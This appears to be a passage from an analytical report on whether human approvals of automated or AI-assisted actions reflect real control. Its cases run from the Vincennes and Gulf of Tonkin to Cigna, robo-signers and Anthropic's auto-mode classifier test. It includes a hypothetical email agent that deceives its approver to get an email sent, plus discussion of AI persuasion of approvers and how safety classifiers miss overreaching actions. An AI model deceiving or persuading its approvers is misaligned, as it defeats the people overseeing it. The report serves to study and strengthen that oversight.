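| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | Someone calls out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge it |
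| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | The captain's air-defence adviser hears repeated reports of falling altitude |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 | The missile hits |

The F-14 report began with a real signal. Aircraft transponders answer radar queries with a code, and the operator saw a military code that the Airbus never sent. The operator's equipment was still querying the area around the airfield, which the Iranian military also used, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. A sailor also checked the flight schedule and found no matching flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to a dark room, a change of time zone and the Airbus's late departure.

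The altitude error is harder to explain. The crew member who reported the descent may have read out the distance, which was falling, instead of the altitude, or confused the two numbers. Navy medical staff suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously fits the data to what they expect. The adviser passed the reports on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him, and the large screens the captain was watching couldn't show altitude in real time.

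At the moment of firing, a complete approval log would have shown that Captain Will Rogers had authorized an attack on track 4131. A recording of the large screen would have supported his decision, because the screen showed an F-14 label and no altitude. A sound recording would have added the reports that the aircraft was descending. Only the ship's computer data would have revealed that those reports were false. A naval laboratory received the data tapes on 6 July and sent its first results two days later, so this evidence was available within about a week.

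The tapes lacked the evidence a verifier would most want. Investigators couldn't extract data from the display system, so they couldn't determine what the captain and the adviser had done at their consoles. The investigators also had to rely on memory for much of what people had said and seen. The ship reported that evening that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending. Fogarty traced one crew member's memory of that figure to the airliner's fall, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

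Rogers's superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, also agreed to the engagement, but he had no usable live data link and couldn't check what the Vincennes told him. In a log, his agreement would look like a valuable second approval, even though it rested on the same false report as Rogers's.

The reviewers disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. General George Crist, who had ordered the investigation, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal, while Crowe doubted that it was decisive. Crowe told reporters that the captain "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. By that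 standard, a lack of information counted in favour of firing. To judge whether information was sufficient, a verifier needs to know the rule the approver had to follow when in doubt, so the log should identify that rule too.

### The attack that did not happen

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the Maddox and another destroyer, the Turner Joy, reported a second attack. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes in response, and Congress passed the resolution that he used to expand the Vietnam War. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, National Security Agency (NSA) historian Robert Hanyok concluded from intercepted messages that the second attack never happened.

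Some of the evidence was bad from the start. Radar contacts appeared and vanished, and the officer directing the Maddox's main guns thought he had been aiming at high waves. The sonar reports of torpedoes came from the noise of the destroyers' own propellers reflecting off their rudders. An American listening station at Phu Bai in South Vietnam had warned of an attack after intercepting an order about "military operations" that named no target. As the destroyers opened fire, the same station reported that two torpedo boats, including one it had expected to attack, were about to be towed away for repairs.

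The patrol's commander expressed doubts within an hour of the supposed battle. An NSA translation in which a North Vietnamese unit reported having "sacrificed two ships" then seemed to settle the question. According to Hanyok, the agency had combined two separate messages. A station at San Miguel in the Philippines had translated the key words as "two comrades", and the North Vietnamese had prepared the message too early for it to cover the whole battle. The losses it reported were probably those of 2 August.

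A log of the approval would have recorded useful times. By Hanyok's account, Johnson had approved the strikes by 14:00 in Washington, and the NSA issued the translation at 14:33, so the first approval couldn't have rested on the translation. But Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs reviewed the evidence shortly before 17:00, and the order to carry out the strikes reached the Pacific command at 19:00. The translation may well be why nobody called off the strikes. McNamara told the Senate in 1968 that the intercepts justified the decision but were not the deciding factor.

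The officials at that review relied on five pieces of evidence, two of which came from the same translation. A sealed copy of their list would have made the case look stronger than it was. The list did not include the report about the towing, which was hours old by then.

Hanyok identified 59 intelligence reports from 3 to 6 August that bore on the supposed attack. The NSA's chronology of October 1964 used six of them, all of which could suggest hostile intent. He estimates that the agency's summaries and chronology left out nearly 90 percent of the relevant material. The first summary came out after Johnson ordered the strike, so this omission can't explain his decision. But it did affect later scrutiny, because the Senate committee that investigated in 1968 received the contents of the chronology.

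Louis Giles, NSA's policy director, replied in the agency's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepted that there had been no attack but denied that the agency had withheld anything. He wrote that it had sent all its intercept reports to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and that Johnson knew about the doubt over "comrades". Hanyok and Giles could both be partly right, since a report can reach a department without reaching the person who decides. A delivery log could confirm Giles's account, but only a record of what Johnson and McNamara saw could show whether they had the contrary evidence.

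Hanyok's study appeared in a classified journal in 2001. The NSA released it in 2005, after a researcher requested it in April 2004, according to the National Security Archive. The public waited 41 years for evidence that had existed on the night of the decision. Hanyok found no order to deceive anyone. He thinks the NSA staff believed in the attack and explained away whatever contradicted it, so even a perfect record of what they selected would not have established a motive.

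### Keeping what the approver did not see

Hanyok could count the omitted reports only because the archive still had them. If it had kept just the six in the chronology, the file would have looked complete. An unlogged email poses the same problem, except that the missing record there is of an action, and here it is of the reasons for one. Hanyok knew from a serial number, T162-64, that a San Miguel translation was probably missing, but he couldn't learn its contents from the number.

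Hanyok and Giles also disagreed about why documents were missing. Giles pointed out that the rules allowed the agency to destroy raw intercepts after the final report. Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, answered that the missing documents were numbered reports and their attachments, not raw intercepts. He also cited a December 1967 memorandum in which the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency placed the original intercepts in an NSA store. A designer should therefore set a retention period for the unused material too, at least as long as the period in which anyone may challenge the decision.

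For each approval, the system can seal two collections of information. The first contains exactly what the approver saw and heard, which protects an honest approver and lets investigators trace a false report to its source. The second contains everything on the subject that had reached the system by the time of the approval, with arrival times, and the owner can combine the hashes of those items into one Merkle root. If at 14:01 the console at a drone station held the clip of children boarding the bus, and the operator approved the strike at 14:02 without seeing it, investigators could prove the omission only by using both collections.

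This won't catch an analyst who hides a clip by keeping it out of the system. The approver also won't see a lot of other material, most of it irrelevant, and after any disaster investigators will find something in it that seems to have been a warning. If staff expect blame for every undisplayed item, they may display everything, and the approver is then likely to miss the item that matters. It would be better to have a short rule on what must be shown, such as any report from the past hour that contradicts the identification of the target. The verifier can then check whether staff followed the rule without judging the decision by hindsight.

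Sealing evidence also would not have protected the people on the aircraft. After the Vincennes inquiry, Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens, and Crowe wanted it to examine adding a simple label, "ascending" or "descending", which could have warned the captain before he fired.

### Cameras that sign their pictures

Some cameras sign their photographs, much as the nuclear-test monitoring stations sign their data. They follow C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a picture came from. A photographer found that the multiple-exposure mode on Nikon's Z6III could combine a new exposure with an existing file that the camera had not produced, and sign the result. If the new exposure was black, the result was the existing picture with a valid Nikon signature. Nikon responded in September 2025 by revoking all the C2PA certificates it had issued to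 Z6III users.

The signature covered the finished file, and an ordinary feature of the camera allowed a picture from elsewhere into that file, so the trick didn't require stealing a key or breaking an algorithm. Revoking the certificates also removed support for genuine photographs signed with them, because a verifier couldn't tell from the signature which photographs the trick had produced.

Drone software routinely merges video from several sources and adds labels. A signature on the merged picture shows that the software produced it, but not that a vehicle shown in it was in front of the camera. Each sensor should therefore sign its own frames before other software can change them, and the log should keep those frames alongside the merged picture.

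Signing the sensor data would not have helped in either historical case. The Vincennes's radar measured the altitude correctly, and a signature on the Gulf of Tonkin sonar data would only have authenticated a recording of the destroyers' own noise.

### A second analyst

Suppose each of two analysts overlooks a wrong identification one time in ten. If they work independently, both will overlook it one time in a hundred. If the second analyst starts from the first one's label, both may still overlook it nearly one time in ten. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Crowe noted that it wasn't clear whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

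People with separate access to the evidence interpreted it correctly. The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away, and its captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft no threat. Members of his crew recalled identifying it as a passenger flight. Nothing in Fogarty's published timeline suggests that this assessment reached Rogers. In the Tonkin case, the San Miguel station read the intercepted "attack" order as a message about refuelling. But San Miguel sent its version at a much lower priority than Phu Bai's emergency warning, and about two hours after the shooting had stopped.

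A second analyst is useful only if their answer reaches the approver in time. The analyst should work from the original data, record a conclusion before seeing the first analyst's, and send it straight to the approver. A correction should be sent at the same priority as the warning it corrects, or the warning will usually arrive first. The log can show whether these steps were followed. These steps take longer than the 20 seconds allowed for a strike order, so the second analyst would have to check the identification before the operator begins the order.

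### When the advice comes from an AI

An AI assistant can persuade an approver without giving false information or hiding anything. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result is more relevant to approvals because donors took an action that cost them money, whereas a debate might change only an opinion.

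Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a slower kind of influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. If approvals work the same way, a designer should worry more about an assistant that argues its case at the moment of decision than about one that slants its answers slightly over many weeks.

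AI persuasion may not affect approvals in the same way it affected donations and opinions on economic policy in the two experiments. A donor isn't breaking any rule by giving, and most questions of economic policy have no correct answer, whereas an approver often has a written policy and a fact to check. Training and accountability could also make approvers harder to persuade. On the other hand, an approver may hear from the same assistant hundreds of times a week and come to depend on it for facts, which neither experiment reproduced. The experiments are evidence that AI persuasion can change what people do and think, but neither measured approvals, so they don't provide an estimate of how many wrong approvals it would cause.

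A firm could measure that itself by planting requests that its policy clearly forbids, showing some approvers the assistant's recommendation and others only the underlying documents, and comparing how often each group approves. If approvers accept 2 percent of the forbidden requests without the recommendation and 12 percent with it, the assistant is weakening the check. The log should also keep the assistant's exact words, including any answers to the approver's questions, because an auditor who sees only the documents will not understand why a careful person approved.

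### Whether a deceived approver has approved

Captain Rogers approved the shot in the sense used here, because he authorized an attack on a particular aircraft before the missiles left the ship. But it would be false to claim that he made an informed decision to shoot down that aircraft.

Contract law in England and the United States makes a similar distinction. If a fraudster tricks someone about what document they are signing, the signature may have no legal effect. If the signer understands the document but signs because of a lie about the facts, the contract usually remains valid until the signer cancels it. The Bybit executives, who thought they were approving a routine transfer, resemble the first signer. An operator who deliberately fires at a vehicle without knowing it has been misidentified resembles the second, except that a missile strike can't be cancelled afterwards.

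It seems better for the verifier to report separately on whether a person authorized the action and whether that person had the information the rules required than to treat every misinformed approval as no approval. Otherwise, an air force could disown any embarrassing strike by blaming the intelligence, and an analyst's honest error would turn a lawful weapon into an unlawful one under the treaty. The finding on information also draws attention to whoever supplied it. After the Vincennes inquiry, Crist issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser for passing on inaccurate reports. Crowe recommended against the letter, and the Defense Secretary had it withdrawn.

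There should be an exception when the party relying on the approval is responsible for the deception. Suppose Zhao's email agent falsely tells alvarez that the law firm has asked for a document, and alvarez approves the email. The grant satisfies policy P-7, so the firm using the agent could count the email as properly approved even though its own agent deceived the approver. P-7 could exclude such grants, and an auditor could enforce the exclusion if the log kept the agent's request, by checking it against the law firm's actual messages.

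The exception is harder to apply to weapons, because targeting software will sometimes misidentify a vehicle without anyone intending it. A treaty could limit the exception to cases where the owner knew the software was unreliable and let operators rely on it anyway. Inspectors would then need the owner's test results as well as the record of the strike.

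## Judging whether the approver exercised control

An operator who has true and sufficient information can still approve a strike without reading any of it. The last of the eight conditions for concluding that a person made the decision is that the approver had the time, the competence and the freedom to refuse. Accounts of meaningful human control make this condition more specific, but they differ on who must meet it and when.

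### What control demands

One philosophical account sets two conditions for control, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the weapon and its operators together respond to the moral reasons of the people responsible. If those people would count children beside the target as a reason to hold fire, the system would hold fire if children appeared. Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. A programmer who knows the software's limits but leaves responsibility to the commander doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the software. On this account, a weapon can be under control without an approval for each shot, and an approval doesn't guarantee control.

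In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) argue that users must be reasonably certain of a weapon's effects where they use it, and must exercise judgement and intent in each attack. Users can do this by limiting the weapon's targets, area and running time, keeping civilians out of the area, and supervising the weapon. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues warn that if a person only rubber-stamps the machine's choice of target, a supposedly remote-controlled weapon could in effect be autonomous. An air force could then have a valid signature for every strike and still break a ban on autonomous weapons.

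A differentiated approach sets different standards for different weapons. People have three roles under it: preventing disasters when the machine errs, bearing criminal responsibility if the attack is a crime, and making the moral decision to take a life. By default, a person must pick the target, either unaided or from a list the software offers. States could agree on exceptions for particular uses, such as letting a defence against incoming shells fire by itself while a supervisor can veto it.

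Gubrud and Altmann set the strictest requirement about information. They require that the commander be able to distinguish combatants from civilians, and weigh the military gain against the civilian harm, "without relying on machine assessment". This rules out relying on automatic target recognition and even on preprocessing of the raw data. Under their rule, a commander who can't judge in this way must hold fire. Taken literally, the rule would exclude most drone video, which software compresses before it reaches the screen. A workable version might let software clean up the picture but not let the commander fire because the software labelled something a target.

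| Requirement | What a valid signature shows | What else a verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| The system would respond if the facts were different (tracking) | The key authorized the action in the case that arose | Tests of what the operator and the software do in other cases |
| Somebody understands the system and accepts blame for it (tracing) | The key belongs to a registered person | Training records, and evidence of what that person knew about the software's limits |
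| Reasonable certainty about effects, with judgement and intent (Boulanin and colleagues) | The key authorized this attack | The limits in force, the operator's screen and signs of a real decision |
| A person picks the target (the differentiated default) | The key authorized the target, whoever picked it | The options on the screen, and a record of who or what first marked the target |
| Judgement without machine assessment (Gubrud and Altmann) | Nothing about the basis for the decision | The original images, and a judgement recorded before the software's label appeared |

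### Genuine approvals with little review

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx flagged claims in which the diagnosis didn't match the test or treatment, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months. A former Cigna doctor said 50 rejections took about ten seconds.

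Cigna replied that PxDx is simple code matching, without AI, for about 50 low-cost procedures. The company automatically pays 94 percent of the claims it processes this way, and the patients have already had their treatment. A rejected claim can be approved later with an updated diagnosis code. These points make a wrong rejection less harmful, but they also suggest that the doctor's signature added very little, since the codes had already determined the result. Cigna says its medical directors review the mismatches, but Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse did.

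After patients sued Cigna, Judge Dale Drozd in 2025 rejected the company's reading of its health plans, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He was deciding whether the lawsuit could continue, not whether Cigna had broken the law. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, and *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gives a trial date of 30 November 2027. Drozd's reasoning that a doctor's click does not fulfil a promise that a doctor will decide would also suit an approval policy.

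American banks had a similar scandal in 2010 over "robo-signers", employees who signed thousands of foreclosure documents without checking them. ProPublica collected their testimony. Jeffrey Stephan of the mortgage company GMAC said he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, possibly 10,000, and that neither he nor his team verified the information in them. An employee of OneWest Bank said she spent no more than 30 seconds on each document and didn't read them all. In *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), Stephan said his training to lead the signing team lasted three days and included no written materials. He recognized his signature on the affidavit in that case but couldn't remember signing it.

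Even at 10,000 documents a month, Stephan would have had about a minute for each if he did nothing else. That is about 50 times as long as Cigna's doctors took, but he didn't check the facts. The time available limits how much an approver could have reviewed, but it isn't evidence that they reviewed anything.

GMAC apologized but said it was confident that the errors "did not result in any inappropriate foreclosures", according to National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer* (2010). Even if GMAC was right, courts had been relying on sworn statements that nobody on Stephan's team had verified. A verifier should therefore assess whether the action was correct separately from whether a person checked it.

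In an April 2024 report by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that a system called Lavender had marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said staff often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The army replied that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

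Much of both accounts could be accurate, because the officers described what staff did and the army described what its rules required. Outsiders could check whether staff followed the rules if they had access to records of when each target appeared, which files the analyst opened and when the approval came.

### A test with 1,053 people

None of these cases shows how often a hurried approver misses something dangerous, because nobody knows how many of the requests were wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment by planting a request that the approver ought to refuse.

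Anthropic ran one on its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default had prompted developers to approve its commands. In August 2026 the company made "auto mode" the default for many customers. In this mode, an AI classifier checks the agent's commands and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the results the company used to justify the change.

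A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6 percent). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

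The published figures are enough to work out how often the two agreed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

If the testers and auto mode had both checked every command and either could have blocked it, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. That assumes the testers would have been just as careful with a classifier also checking the commands.

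Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the drop could also have occurred if testers who approved everything quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to present the dangerous command, so it is hard to separate the two effects.

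The setting could have biased the result in either direction. People may have clicked through to finish the job because they had nothing of their own to lose, or taken more care than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it sells Claude Code and advertises that auto mode lets the agent work for longer without interruption. But the catch rate was only 13.6 percent, so the setting would have to have lowered it a great deal for one-by-one approval to look like a strong safeguard.

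Anthropic's data from ordinary use are less clear. Users approve 97 percent of permission requests, but most requests are probably harmless, so a careful user would approve most of them too. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. People who chose auto mode may have been doing different work, so the mode may not explain the whole gap.

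### What a log can measure

A log can hold evidence about the quality of review, such as the time spent on each request, the share of requests refused, the approver's workload and the results of planted tests. But an organization that expects an auditor to look at these figures can manipulate them.

Very short decision times, like those at Cigna, rule out careful review, but long ones are weak evidence of it because the approver may have left the request open while doing something else. A firm could also disable the "approve" button for the first 30 seconds, which would raise the average time without making anyone read the request. Managers may also use time logs to hurry approvers. According to an article republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance, and medical directors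 objected that they couldn't do the job well in that time.

A refusal rate means little unless the auditor knows how many requests deserved refusal. Suppose 1 percent of requests are dangerous. An approver who refuses exactly those has a refusal rate of 1 percent. Another who refuses 3 percent of requests at random has a higher rate but catches, on average, only 3 percent of the dangerous ones. A firm can also raise the rate by telling staff to refuse a few harmless requests each day and approve them when they come back. The log should also record what followed each refusal, because if a manager overruled every one, the approver had no real freedom to refuse.

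**Workload.** The auditor can count how many requests each person handled in an hour and how many machines that person was supervising. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run uncrewed vehicles safely:

*people = vehicles + payloads + 1*

Four drones with one payload each would need nine people, including a safety officer, so a log in which one operator ran all four would be a warning sign. An air force could hide this by spreading the approvals over nine keys while one person did the work. According to a former legal assistant at one American law firm, the office manager taught colleagues to forge her signature because she had too many documents to sign.

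**Planted test cases.** These come closest to testing the tracking condition, because they show what the approver does when the facts call for a refusal. They also give a catch rate with a known margin of error. If approvers catch a share *p* of *n* planted cases, a standard 95 percent confidence interval (the Wilson interval) is

*(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)*, with *z* = 1.96

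For Anthropic's testers, *p* is 143/1,053, or 13.6 percent, and the interval runs from 11.6 to 15.8 percent. The interval accounts for chance variation but not for differences between paid testers and developers working on their own code.

Judging one operator is harder. If operator 12 catches 3 of 20 planted cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the operator's catch rate runs from 5 to 36 percent, which is too wide to rank the operator against colleagues. An operator would have to catch 59 planted cases in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, a catch rate of at least 95 percent. Testing a whole team and publishing the team's result makes more sense.

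A firm can cheat on tests of its approvers by warning them, planting only obvious cases, or running the tests in the first ten minutes of a shift. Approvers may also learn to recognize the tests, for example if every planted email goes to an address that appears nowhere else. An outside tester should therefore write the cases and choose the times. The tester can send the auditor a hash of the full list beforehand, so that the firm can't drop the cases its approvers missed.

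Planted cases also conflict with the rule that the screen must show the action that will run. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers approved one command while the system held a different one. If approvers sign what they see, the test produces a valid signature on an action that must never run. Each planted order should therefore carry a one-time number that the gate will reject, and the log should mark the entry as a test after the approver responds.

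For weapons, even this may be too dangerous during real operations. An operator who thinks an order might be a test could approve a strike on a bus, believing no missile will be fired. Testing on the same consoles in a simulator avoids that risk, but operators will probably be more alert there than in the tenth hour of a night shift.

### Who should answer for a careless approval

An air force could reply that a signature doesn't have to prove careful thought, and that operator 12 answers for the strike because they signed, however quickly they decided. This argument has some merit, since people who expect to answer for a decision have a reason to look harder, and a court needs a person to put on trial. Gubrud and Altmann would not let the commander or the operator escape responsibility by blaming the system's technical limitations.

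The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish objects that blame tends to fall on the person nearest the machine, who may have had little control over it. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but this person protects the technology and its maker by taking the blame.

After the fatal self-driving Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking away from the road, so the blame had some basis. But Uber had left one person alone to watch an automated system for hours. Boulanin and colleagues explain that people are bad at this because their attention varies and they watch a system less closely the more reliable it seems. The same study describes a "moral buffer", in which users shift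 responsibility for the consequences onto the machine. An operator may therefore feel that the software made the decision, while the air force points to the operator's signature.

Elish's objection is convincing when the approver had no realistic chance to check or refuse. But some approvers have the time and the evidence and still don't look, so approvers should sometimes answer for what they sign. A better response than excusing them all is to require more signatures. Whoever sets the number of approvals per hour, decides how much training is enough and accepts the software's error rate could sign those decisions in the same log. Cigna's rejection letters carried a doctor's name, but the patients who received them couldn't see who had designed the process. If a GMAC manager had signed an instruction assigning one employee up to 10,000 documents a month, homeowners' lawyers would not have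 needed Stephan's testimony to find out who was responsible for the pace.

### Whether fewer approvals would give more control

Suppose alvarez has one hour a day for approvals and the agent has 200 emails to send. That leaves 18 seconds for each. If the agent groups the emails into ten lists, alvarez has six minutes for each list and can ask why a press address is on one of them.

Anthropic's figures somewhat support this idea. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for single commands. People evidently engage more with plans, but a developer may reject one because another design would be neater, and a plan contains much more to disagree with than a command to list some files. Nobody planted dangerous plans in the experiment, so the share that users would catch is unknown.

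A broad approval also needs something to enforce its limits. Auto mode let through 11 percent of the planted commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. An auditor who relied on such a classifier would sometimes credit people with approvals they never gave. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

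For emails and code, a person can reasonably approve the plan, let software check each action against it, and review only the exceptions. The planted tests should then cover both the plans and the exceptions.

This arrangement is less suitable for strikes, because a plan to attack a vehicle can go out of date as soon as a bus stops beside it. A commander can approve the plan, but an operator should still decide on each shot. Boulanin and colleagues hold that human involvement at earlier stages can't replace control at the point of use. The differentiated approach also excludes weapons that choose targets by themselves after launch, unless the limits on area and time are so tight that the choice is still reliably the operator's.

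Giving that operator more time means assigning fewer strikes to each operator. The gate on the drone could enforce this if it shared a count with the other drones and refused any order that took an operator's key above, say, six strikes an hour. An air force under heavy attack would then need to train more operators or fire less often, and would probably want an emergency override. The log should record who used the override and for how long.
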